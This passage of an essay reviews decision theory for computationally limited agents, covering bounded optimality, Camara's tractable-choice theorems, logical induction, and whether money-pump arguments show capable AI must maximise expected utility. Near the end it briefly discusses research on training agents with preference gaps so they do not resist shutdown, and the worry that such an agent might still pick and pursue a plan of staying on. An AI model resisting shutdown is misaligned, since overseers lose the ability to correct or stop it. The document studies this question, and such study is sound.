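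Working out when to stop thinking also takes time. Estimating whether another minute's thought would improve a move might take 20 seconds. Deciding whether the estimate is worth 20 seconds takes time too, so an agent that had to justify every step of its thinking in this way would never begin.

Cutting off the regress after one step doesn't help much. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), point out that choosing the best series of computations is often harder than the original decision. A chess program that can examine only 1,000 positions would ideally examine the 1,000 that lead to the best move, but identifying them would require doing most of the analysis first. Good suggested a simple stopping procedure for chess that was nearly practical but far from optimal. Using such a procedure for any single move is hard to justify by the standard of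 type II rationality.

### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to stop judging single decisions and judge the program that makes them. Let f be any function from what an agent has observed to what it does next, and let V be the expected utility of the results, averaged over the environments the agent might face. A perfectly rational agent uses the best function of all:

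f_opt = arg max V(f, E), over all functions f.

Often no program can compute this function before it is time to act. A bounded-optimal agent uses the best program l that its machine M can run:

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M).

E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and L(M) is the set of programs for the machine. V(l, M, E) already accounts for slowness, because a program that computes for too long acts too late. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (about 2^67,000,000), so at least one must be the best.

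Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must sort each letter before the next arrives. Suppose that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and that a correctly sorted letter scores 1 and any other letter scores 0. The machine has three reading rules.

| Rule | Running time | Accuracy if it finishes | Average score | Average score on a machine twice as fast |
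|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 20% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 70% | 0.21 | 0.455 |

Rule 3 is the most accurate, but it finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so its average score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Rule 2 finishes for half of them and scores 0.25. The machine could also run several rules in sequence and use the best answer it has when the next letter comes, but no sequence beats 0.25. Running rule 2 is therefore bounded-optimal, because no other program does better on average on this machine. Rule 3 would have done better whenever nine seconds happen to pass before the next letter, but the machine can't know in advance when that will happen. On a machine twice as fast, rule 3 beats rule 2, so the right program depends on the hardware as well as the task.

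A sequence of rules can outperform a single rule when there are more rules to choose from. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% at the ideal letter rate, with no extra computing power.

Bounded optimality ends the regress because a designer or a learning process chooses the agent's program beforehand. Finding the best program is quick for the sorting machine, but Russell and Subramanian expected it to be difficult for more complex agents. They therefore defined a looser standard, under which a program counts as good if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would let it match every rival in the worst case. In the sorting example, a program with no information about when letters will arrive can match the best specialised program if its machine is four times faster.

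### Deciding each matter separately

The definition of bounded optimality does not require the best program to obey the axioms of rational choice. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Modibo Camara (2021) investigated what a limited agent gives up by obeying them.

In Camara's model, an agent faces n decisions, and the outcome is a list of amounts x₁, …, xₙ, such as the income from each of n assets. Each decision offers a short list of lotteries, and the agent can choose any one from each list. Camara calls the resulting set of combinations a product menu. Forty decisions with two options each involve only 80 lotteries, but they allow 2^40, or about a trillion, combinations. Camara calls an agent rational if its choices maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, both on product menus and between any two complete lotteries. The agent is tractable if a program can always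 find its choices in polynomial time.

The difficulty here comes from lotteries that can depend on the same events, which ties the decisions together, and not from a limited budget, as in the knapsack problem. If all the amounts were certain, an agent that wanted more of everything could take the largest amount in each decision. But suppose someone can eat only one piece of fruit before it spoils, and for each of two fruits must choose between a ticket that pays out on heads and a ticket that pays out on tails, with the same coin flip deciding both. Considered separately for each fruit, the two tickets are equally good, but one ticket of each kind guarantees a piece of fruit, while two heads tickets provide fruit only half the time.

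With many decisions, this sort of coordination can be NP-hard. Suppose a host must settle many yes-or-no questions about a party, such as whether to serve wine. Each guest has two wishes and will come if the host grants at least one. Attracting as many guests as possible is a version of MAX 2-SAT, which is NP-hard. Camara shows how to turn the host's problem into a product menu. A lottery draws one guest at random, and each of the host's answers pays 1 if it grants one of that guest's wishes and 0 otherwise. If the agent's utility is the largest of the amounts it receives, as with the fruit, then its expected utility is the share of guests who come. An agent that always found the best combination quickly would therefore solve the host's problem quickly.

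Camara's Theorem 1 extends this to all utility functions that are symmetric, meaning that it doesn't matter which decision an amount comes from. If P differs from NP, a rational and tractable agent with symmetric preferences must have a utility function of the form

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

Such an agent can make the best choice in each decision while ignoring the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. The converse also holds on product menus if f is easy to compute.

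By the theorem, an investor who cares only about her total income must be risk neutral if she is to obey the usual axioms and choose quickly on every menu. The axioms alone would let her be as cautious as she likes. Her utility function is symmetric, since a dollar is worth the same whichever asset it comes from, so the theorem requires it to be a sum of separate terms. An extra dollar from one asset then adds the same utility however much the others pay, which means it adds the same utility whatever her total income is. She would therefore take an even chance of $100,001 or nothing over a certain $50,000. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of an insurer whose utility is logarithmic in its total takings. A single wildfire can affect many of its contracts, so it has to consider them together, and doing that perfectly is NP-hard.

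People tend to bracket narrowly, making each decision separately. Ellis and Freeman's *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68% to 78% of experimental subjects as narrow bracketers and only 6% to 13% as considering their decisions jointly. Computational limits can't fully explain this, because such experiments involve only a few decisions at a time.

### Deciding some things first

Many preferences aren't symmetric. In another of Camara's examples, a person chooses where to live and how much to buy of products such as petrol and snow boots. How much she values each product depends on the city, but not on the other products. With two cities and 20 products, each of which she can buy or not, there are about two million combinations. Instead of comparing them all, she can decide about each product separately for each city, which takes 80 evaluations, and then compare the two resulting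 plans. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

His Theorems 2 and 3 describe when such methods are enough. They use a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between two dots if the value of one choice depends on the other. Deleting dots or merging connected ones can reduce the graph until every remaining dot is connected to every other. The largest number of dots that can remain is its Hadwiger number. In the city example it is 2, however many products there are. (Camara gives 1, but the city and any one product are already a connected pair.) Under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, a rational agent can be tractable only if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. On product menus, this condition is also sufficient if the utility function is easy to compute and the program can have some advance information for each size of menu. So the agent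 can let some of its decisions interact, but not most. If its preferences are symmetric, either every pair interacts or none does, which leads back to Theorem 1.

### The trilemma

Suppose an agent has a goal that is intractable to maximise exactly, such as the square root of total income. It could obey the axioms by maximising a different, easier utility function. Or it could use a quick method that usually does well by its real goal and accept some inconsistency. Camara's Theorem 4 shows that for many goals the first approach can do arbitrarily badly, while the second can guarantee at least half of the best possible expected payoff.

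The proof uses a menu on which an agent does badly if it makes each decision separately. In an example with 100 decisions and 102 equally likely events, the agent's payoff is the square root of its total winnings. Each decision offers a common ticket, which pays 1 in events 101 and 102, or an individual ticket, which pays 1 only in the event with that decision's number. The common ticket is twice as likely to pay, so an agent that prefers more to less and decides separately always takes it. It then has a 2 in 102 chance of winning 100, for an expected payoff of 0.196. The best combination is one common ticket and 99 individual ones, which pays a total of 1 in all but one of the events, for an expected payoff of 0.99. The agent that decides separately gets about 20% of that, and with 10,000 decisions it gets about 2%. Dynamic bracketing doesn't avoid the problem, because a tractable agent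 that obeys the axioms must still treat a large group of decisions as separate, and the menu can be built from those decisions.

A simple "greedy" method does much better. It makes the decisions in order, taking earlier choices into account and treating all later decisions as if they will pay nothing. On this menu it starts with a common ticket. It then takes only individual tickets, because each adds 1 in one event, while a second common ticket would add only √2 − 1, or 0.41, in each of two events. The result is the best combination. Camara proved that the greedy method always gets at least half the best expected payoff if the goal never falls as amounts rise, has diminishing returns and is easy to compute.

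The greedy method breaks the continuity axiom because no improvement in later decisions can make up for even the slightest loss in the first. Camara also shows how to improve on any fast method that obeys the axioms. The agent runs both that method and the greedy one, then uses whichever result better serves its real goal. This combined method never does worse than the original on any product menu and does better on some, but it isn't consistent with any single utility function. The agent therefore has to give up speed, consistency with the axioms, or a guaranteed share of the best payoff.

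### How far Camara's results reach

These results all depend on unproved assumptions about computation. Theorem 1 needs only P ≠ NP, which 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed. The trilemma requires that NP-hard problems remain intractable even if the program gets a hint of reasonable length, shared by all problems of the same size. The result on dynamic bracketing requires the stronger assumption that a standard NP-hard problem takes exponential time even with such a hint.

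The results also concern worst cases. Camara (2023), in *Tractable Choice*, replies to this objection with the example of an algorithm that solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year over the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and choose something suboptimal in the remaining cases. That may be sensible, but the agent is then no longer an exact maximiser, so the example supports the claim that the standard definition of rationality is too strict. This reply defends Theorem 1 well but works less well for the trilemma, because the guaranteed share of the best payoff is itself a worst-case measure. An agent that rarely met menus like the one with 102 events could obey the axioms and still do well on average.

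With a budget, the menu is no longer a product menu, and maximising even a sum of separate terms becomes the knapsack problem, so deciding each matter separately is no longer enough. The theorems also require an agent to handle product menus of any length, but a real agent may meet only a limited range of them and could in principle memorise the answers for those. In a model of shopping without risk, Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a tractable one does too. Camara's limits therefore apply to an agent's whole pattern of choice, and a short record of its behaviour may not reveal them.

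The main claims have stayed the same since 2021. The abstract of Camara's November 2024 talk repeats them, and in April 2026 Camara's website listed the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

### Believing without knowing every consequence

Beliefs raise a similar problem. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as likely as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as any mathematical truth does, so an agent that obeys the laws must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. This is the same logical omniscience that required the knapsack shopper to be certain of the best bundle before working it out. Probability theory lets an agent be unsure how a hidden coin landed, because thinking can't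 reveal that, but not about a digit it hasn't had time to calculate.

Real agents have to use provisional estimates. Good called these dynamic probabilities, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that they can't be expected to obey the standard laws of probability, because obeying those laws takes computation. The difficult part is saying what makes one set of estimates better than another.

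Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and an agent that gives the claim a probability of 30% will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

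Suppose the agent keeps pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader who sells one share in each claim pays out $1 about a tenth of the time, and so earns about 20 cents a share. The trader could do this forever, so a logical inductor's price must eventually approach 10 cents, unless there is some fast way to predict the digits. Or suppose a program can't output both 0 and 1, but the agent prices each output at 60 cents. A trader can sell both shares for $1.20 and never have to pay out more than $1. A logical inductor learns to correct this sort of error too, often long before it could run the programs and check.

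The logical induction criterion weakens the requirement that nobody can construct a Dutch book against the agent. That requirement rules out every set of bets that guarantees a profit, including bets that only someone with a proof of a hard theorem could find. Logical induction restricts only what efficient traders can win, and it permits them limited winnings. A logical inductor's probabilities may therefore be incoherent at any given time, though they become coherent in the limit.

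Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion, but they call the algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to correct its errors. It also doesn't choose what to think about or what to do.

### Learning which advice to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, the agent picks an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then learns the actual reward. It also has a collection of hypotheses, efficient programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

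The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total predicted.

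For example, suppose each decision is between a known amount and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts a payoff of 0.9 will lose credibility, because it falls short by about 0.4 per test. One that predicts 0.49 will usually do slightly better than predicted, so the agent can't go on rejecting it. The agent therefore learns to take the bet when the known amount is below 0.5 and decline it when the amount is above 0.5, whereas standard theory would require it to calculate the digit.

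Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the funds it has. The winner determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that overpromise run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but never stops, so that it can bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

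If one option always guarantees a given reward, and Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. This protects it in the long run against schemes that would leave it with less than it could have had for certain. The result also covers a case that logically omniscient agents can't handle. Option A pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program would choose A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose A would know that B was worth 1, and would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, it would know that B was worth nothing, and would choose A. Either way, what it knew about its own choice would turn out to be false. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns that B pays nothing whenever it chooses B, and settles on A.

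These guarantees apply only in the limit, so they don't determine how to make any particular decision. The agent also considers only the immediate reward from each decision, not its effect on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents, though easier to construct than boundedly optimal ones, may choose badly for a long time. Bounded optimality would give good performance from the start but is generally hard to achieve.

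### Breaking the axioms on purpose

It can therefore make sense to design a limited agent that breaks the axioms. Someone building an automated investor might want it to be cautious about total income and to choose quickly among any number of assets. If Camara's assumptions hold, making the investor perfectly consistent would mean giving up any guarantee of a decent result, and the greedy method would be a better choice. An observer could infer from the investor's inconsistencies that it wasn't an exact maximiser, but not that a more consistent design would have done better.

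Limited computation doesn't justify every inconsistency. Camara notes that if a program can compute a utility function efficiently, it can easily choose among three listed lotteries by evaluating all of them. An agent with circular preferences among the three would save almost no computation. The best design for a limited agent might therefore obey the axioms on short menus and break them on long ones.

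## Whether breaking the rules leaves an agent open to loss

According to a well-known argument, an agent that breaks the axioms to save computation can lose things it values and get nothing in return, so capable AI systems will end up obeying the axioms. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is probably the most persuasive one. The argument has four steps.

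1. Any agent that breaks one of the four axioms will follow a dominated strategy in some series of choices. This means that another available strategy would have left it better off in some way it cares about, and worse off in none.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable AI agents will obey the axioms.
4. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they will then act as if they maximised expected utility.

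The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of something like premise 1, although Gustafsson concludes that rational agents ought to obey the axioms, not that AI systems will. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that premise 1 is false. Whether a violation leaves an agent open to loss depends on which axiom it breaks.

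### Circular preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A. It has A again but is $3 poorer, so it would have done better to refuse all three trades. In Yudkowsky's version, the options are pizza toppings and the loss is a penny. Any of the six strict rankings of three toppings would prevent the loss, so the argument gives no reason to think pineapple is better than mushroom.

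An agent that foresees the later offers can escape this particular scheme. Suppose that refusing a swap ends the trading. When the agent has C, it can see that accepting B will lead it to accept A next, at a total cost of $3. It prefers C to A, so it refuses B and keeps C, having paid $1 for something it likes better than what it started with.

The same agent also loses money on a different set of offers. It can take A now for a $1 fee, or wait. If it waits, it can take B or wait again. If it waits again, it gets a free choice between C and A. At that last step it would choose C. At the second step it would therefore take B, because it prefers B to C. At the first step, then, waiting would get it B, and it prefers A even with the fee. So it pays $1 for A, which it could have had for nothing by waiting twice. To get A without the fee, it would have to choose A over C at the last step, against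 its own preferences.

Whether a money pump causes a loss depends on what the agent cares about. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. The redescription problem therefore affects the pumps as well as the axioms, and anyone who uses a pump to predict behaviour must first specify what the preferences are about.

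Transitivity also requires more than the absence of cycles. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. A commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that such an agent will pay $1 to trade C for B, pay $1 to trade B for A, and then accept $1 to trade A for C, for a net loss of $1.

If the agent instead has a preferential gap between A and C, $1 may not be enough to make it give up A. Another commenter suggested letting such an agent choose between A and C. If it takes C, it will pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, which it could have had for free. Thornley replied that an agent that foresees these offers will take A, because it knows that choosing C means ending up with A minus two pennies. The commenter noted that the same agent would take A even if that cost a penny, although it might have taken C if no more offers were coming, so it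 is paying to avoid extra options. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, but the agent never ends up with something it likes less than another thing it could have had. The commenter decided that this was close enough to a loss to justify keeping transitivity. That seems reasonable, though it's no longer an argument from sure loss.

### Preferential gaps

Completeness matters most to the dispute, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume it. The standard money pump against incomplete preferences comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be a Fabergé egg plus a dollar, let A-minus be the egg alone, and let B be a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has a gap between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar. It might trade A for B and then B for A-minus, since it doesn't prefer what it gives up in either trade, and so end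 up a dollar poorer.

Its preferences didn't force it to do this, however, since it could have kept the album at the second trade. Thornley proposes that agents with gaps in their preferences follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse the egg alone.

Thornley also shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose the policy rules out some option because it is worse than the egg and the dollar. Anything worse than that option is also worse than the egg and the dollar, so the policy rules that out too. The agent therefore never has to take the worse of two options. And it will always have something left to choose, because it would not have traded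 in the first place if everything that could follow was worse than what it had. (The policy needed one repair. If someone turns down $50 for a lottery ticket and the ticket loses, they should still accept $40 afterwards. Thornley now applies the policy only until the agent learns how some uncertain event turned out.)

Gustafsson's defence of completeness rests on two further assumptions. The first is that only what the agent can still get should affect whether a choice is rational. When the agent holds the album and someone offers it the egg, the dollar it gave up earlier is irrelevant, so taking the egg can't be irrational. The second is that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. The whole series loses a dollar and the second trade was fine, so the first trade must have been the mistake. The general rule is never to give up A for a choice between B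 and A-minus. Gustafsson uses this rule to build a longer series of offers in which every step is rationally required and an agent with gaps in its preferences still ends up worse off.

This argument is respectable as a claim about what rationality requires, but I doubt many people would accept the rule on its own merits. A commenter on Thornley's post imagined someone with no preference between apples and bananas. Under the rule, this person must take a banana now over a later choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even though they could take the apple later. The argument is weaker as a prediction about AI, because it holds only if future systems ignore their past choices, and software can easily keep a record of what it has turned down.

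### What the theorems establish

Defenders of the exploitation argument often support premise 1 by citing theorems instead of particular money pumps. Thornley went through these theorems and found that none of them has premise 1 as its conclusion.

| Theorem | Conclusion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit an expected utility function | Any connection between breaking the axioms and loss |
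| Dutch book theorems | Someone can sell an agent a set of bets that is sure to lose if its probabilities break the laws of probability | Any condition on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities, none of them zero | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

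The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that breaking the rules leaves an agent open to loss. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that leaving out the theorem's assumptions was a harmless mistake. Thornley replied in 2024 that those assumptions include completeness and transitivity, which are a large part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to Thornley's title. He argued that by the same reasoning, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because people can dispute their assumptions. This is a fair complaint about the title. If "coherence theorem" means any theorem about consistent agents, then coherence theorems exist, but premise 1 still doesn't follow from them.

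Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing proof in the comments. He argued that a trader can pump an agent with circular preferences. If the agent has a gap between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. Once completeness and transitivity were established, the complete class theorem would complete the proof. The argument fails for an agent that follows Thornley's policy, because that agent does object to some of the swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated strategies but that nobody could describe as an expected utility maximiser. The agent has to be powerful because even a rock avoids every pump, by doing nothing. Thornley answered with an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that has a gap between A and B, and Yudkowsky asked what it would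 actually do. Nobody in the thread gave a worked example of a useful machine with gaps. This is a weakness in the case against expecting complete preferences, although it doesn't rescue premise 1.

### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Even if gaps in preferences needn't lead to losses, an agent might do better without them. John Wentworth once argued that agents with incomplete preferences could avoid exploitation, but changed his mind after a discussion with Nate Soares. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents* (2023) explains why, using the example of a pizza they share. Each can veto any change of topping. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom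 to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Both would gain from a contract. Wentworth agrees to allow the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, each with some probability. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which they both want. A pair that has signed such a contract no longer has the gaps, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps will tend to get rid of them.

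Thornley replied in the comments that this result depends on the veto rule, under which the pair considers only the trade in front of it. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects any series of trades if another available series leads to something it prefers, and otherwise chooses freely. A pair that followed this rule and foresaw both swaps would trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without a contract.

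Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which trades will come up. Suppose an agent with A can swap it for B, after which there is an even chance that someone will offer to trade A-plus, a slightly better version of A, for B. If the agent swaps, it can end up with either A-plus or B, which is no worse than A. Another commenter argued that keeping A is therefore a mistake. Thornley's answer uses four options and a coin flip.

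| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| B for certain | B | B |
| First gamble | B-minus | A-plus |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Second gamble | A-minus | B-plus |

The agent has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. Under the commenter's principle, it should prefer one option to another whenever the first is better on one side of the coin and not worse on the other. It should then prefer B to the first gamble, because B is better than B-minus on heads and there is a gap on tails. By the same reasoning, it should prefer the first gamble to A, A to the second gamble, and the second gamble to B. These preferences form a cycle, so the principle can't be right for agents with gaps. The commenter later accepted that the Caprice Rule avoids money pumps.

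Gaps in an agent's preferences still make it hard to say how it should gamble. Suppose a coin decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right one, plus a dollar, so it seems obviously better. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, even with the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent must prefer the left box, but others think it may take either.

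### Petersen's proofs

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a rule for agents with gaps in their preferences and proves what the rule achieves. The agent compares whole plans and discards every plan it likes less than another available plan, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It then chooses freely among the remaining plans, except any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier.

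Petersen distinguishes preferences that force an agent into a loss from preferences that merely allow one, as with the egg and the album. When outcomes are certain, an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being forced into a loss even if it never looks ahead. If it looks ahead and uses Petersen's rule, it also avoids the losses its preferences merely allow. This remains true under uncertainty as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, and an agent that works backwards from its final choices doesn't need even that condition. The agent's preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as they contain no loop of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference.

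These results would matter less if the rule slowly filled in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Charlie Steiner had raised this worry about Thornley's policy, since an agent that always acts consistently with its past choices may look from the outside like one with complete preferences. Petersen proves that when an agent discovers choices it hadn't foreseen, but no new outcomes, the gaps don't change. New outcomes may close some gaps, but only up to a limit. For example, if the outcomes fall into ten groups, and the agent can compare any two outcomes within a group but none across groups, there will always be at least ten outcomes among which it can still choose freely.

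For choices that the agent did foresee, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks one and starts walking. Once it is on its way to the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule never preferred hay. A commenter replied that in some applications only the agent's behaviour matters. Thornley hopes to train AI agents to have preference gaps between being shut down and staying on, so that they won't resist shutdown. If such an agent picks a plan that involves staying on, and from then on acts like a maximiser with that goal, the fact that it could have picked another plan offers little reassurance. I think the commenter is right about any single plan. The gap visibly affects behaviour only across separate occasions, when the agent may choose differently each time.

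### Independence

The pump against agents that break independence uses a series of choices with a chance event in the middle. Allais's lotteries provide an example. C pays 100 million francs on tickets 1 to 11, and D pays 500 million on tickets 2 to 11. Suppose an agent has C but prefers D, and pays one franc to swap. Someone then draws a ticket and reveals only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, the agent gets nothing and has lost a franc. If it is, the agent now has ten chances in eleven of 500 million, and can swap this for a certain 100 million. Someone who dislikes risking a certain fortune will probably pay another franc to do so. The agent ends up with exactly what C would have paid, minus one or two francs. (An agent that would rather keep the gamble at that point, but prefers Allais's A to B, loses money in the same way if it starts with B.)

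An agent that plans ahead avoids this loss, because it foresees that it would swap back and so never pays for D. But planning ahead exposes it to another loss. Suppose the agent has D from the start and knows that, if the ticket is one of the first eleven, the agent will be offered a free switch to the certain 100 million. It knows it would accept, which would turn D into C. Because it prefers D, it pays a franc now to have the later offer cancelled, when it could have kept both D and the franc by turning the offer down.

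An agent can avoid both pumps by following the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990). A resolute agent decides at the start to hold D and refuse the switch, then sticks to that decision, so it pays nothing and gets D. But if the ticket turns out to be one of the first eleven, the agent has to turn down a guaranteed 100 million that it would by then prefer.

Gustafsson rejects resolute choice, and following a plan one no longer likes does seem odd. But an agent that can't follow such a plan will fare worse in other situations. In a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if they will pay on arrival. A traveller who reconsiders at every step would have no reason to pay once in town, so a driver who can tell this will leave them in the desert. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational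 person should keep to the plan in such cases, but designers can build a machine that does. So the pump gives an agent reason to obey independence only if the agent decides afresh at each step.

The older literature was also fairly cautious here. The economist Jerry Green's 1987 argument assumed all the other axioms and, as Thornley notes, offered "only a qualified bolstering" of independence. For agents with gaps in their preferences, there is an argument against the axiom. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that an agent that prefers one lottery to another must also prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This principle is hard to deny and holds automatically for complete preferences, but Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence if an agent has gaps across a rich enough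 range of options.

### Continuity, and what is left of premise 1

Nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss to an agent that breaks continuity. Adam Bales makes this point in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and describes the nearest thing to one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it still prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of C, and the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. The agent gets something for its penny every time, though paying may look foolish. Bales suggests that an AI system might behave like this on purpose, for example if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

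The table shows what an agent risks by breaking each axiom.

| Axiom | Possible loss | How the agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A sure loss if its preferences form a cycle, even if it plans ahead | Sometimes choosing what it likes less |
| Completeness | A sure loss if it forgets or ignores what it gave up | Refusing anything worse than what it turned down |
| Independence | A sure loss if it decides afresh at each step | Keeping to a plan that it may come to dislike |
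| Continuity | No sure loss | Nothing to avoid |

Premise 1 is therefore not true of every axiom. It is most defensible for cyclic preferences. For the completeness axiom, the remedy has almost no downside when an agent knows what offers are coming. An agent that doesn't know can lose out whether or not its preferences are complete. Even if it ranks every option, it can turn down A in the hope of something better and then find that only A-minus is left.

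### Does anyone run the pump?

Premise 2 also has problems. Bales points out that being exploitable harms an agent only if someone exploits it. The exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the relevant goods. If the agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone who has the mineral can profit from them. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent against the usual methods of exploitation, which are fraud, threats, and better knowledge of the market.

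Some institutions seem to succeed despite having circular preferences. On a company board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still let their boards vote, so presumably the resulting losses are small or voting has benefits that outweigh them.

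Fixing a cycle may also leave an agent worse off than keeping it. Suppose an AI system with circular preferences, including one for C over A, designs a successor with consistent preferences. It has to leave out one of its own preferences, and if it leaves out that one, the successor might pay to swap C for A, which the first system considers a change for the worse.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when no one is exploiting the agent. In one example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. No one she traded with meant her any harm, but she lost 3 apples because she used a different exchange rate each time. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives. If the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver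 transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, moving the money would save more people. Leaving aside options too big for the budget, an administrator who can't save more lives by moving money around must be acting as if each life had the same price in dollars, even if they find the idea repugnant.

This is a good answer to Bales's point about exploiters, since budgets and trade-offs are common, but it doesn't restore the case for completeness. An administrator might have a preferential gap between saving one child and saving four pensioners, and choose one exchange rate for this year's budget and another for next year's. This is wasteful if money can move between the two budgets, but not if they are separate. With movable money, giving up 8 pensioners to save 2 children in one year, and 2 children to save 6 pensioners in the next, leaves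 2 more pensioners dead and no more children alive. So an agent has reason to use one rate across decisions that draw on the same resources, but not to have a fixed rate for every choice it could ever face.

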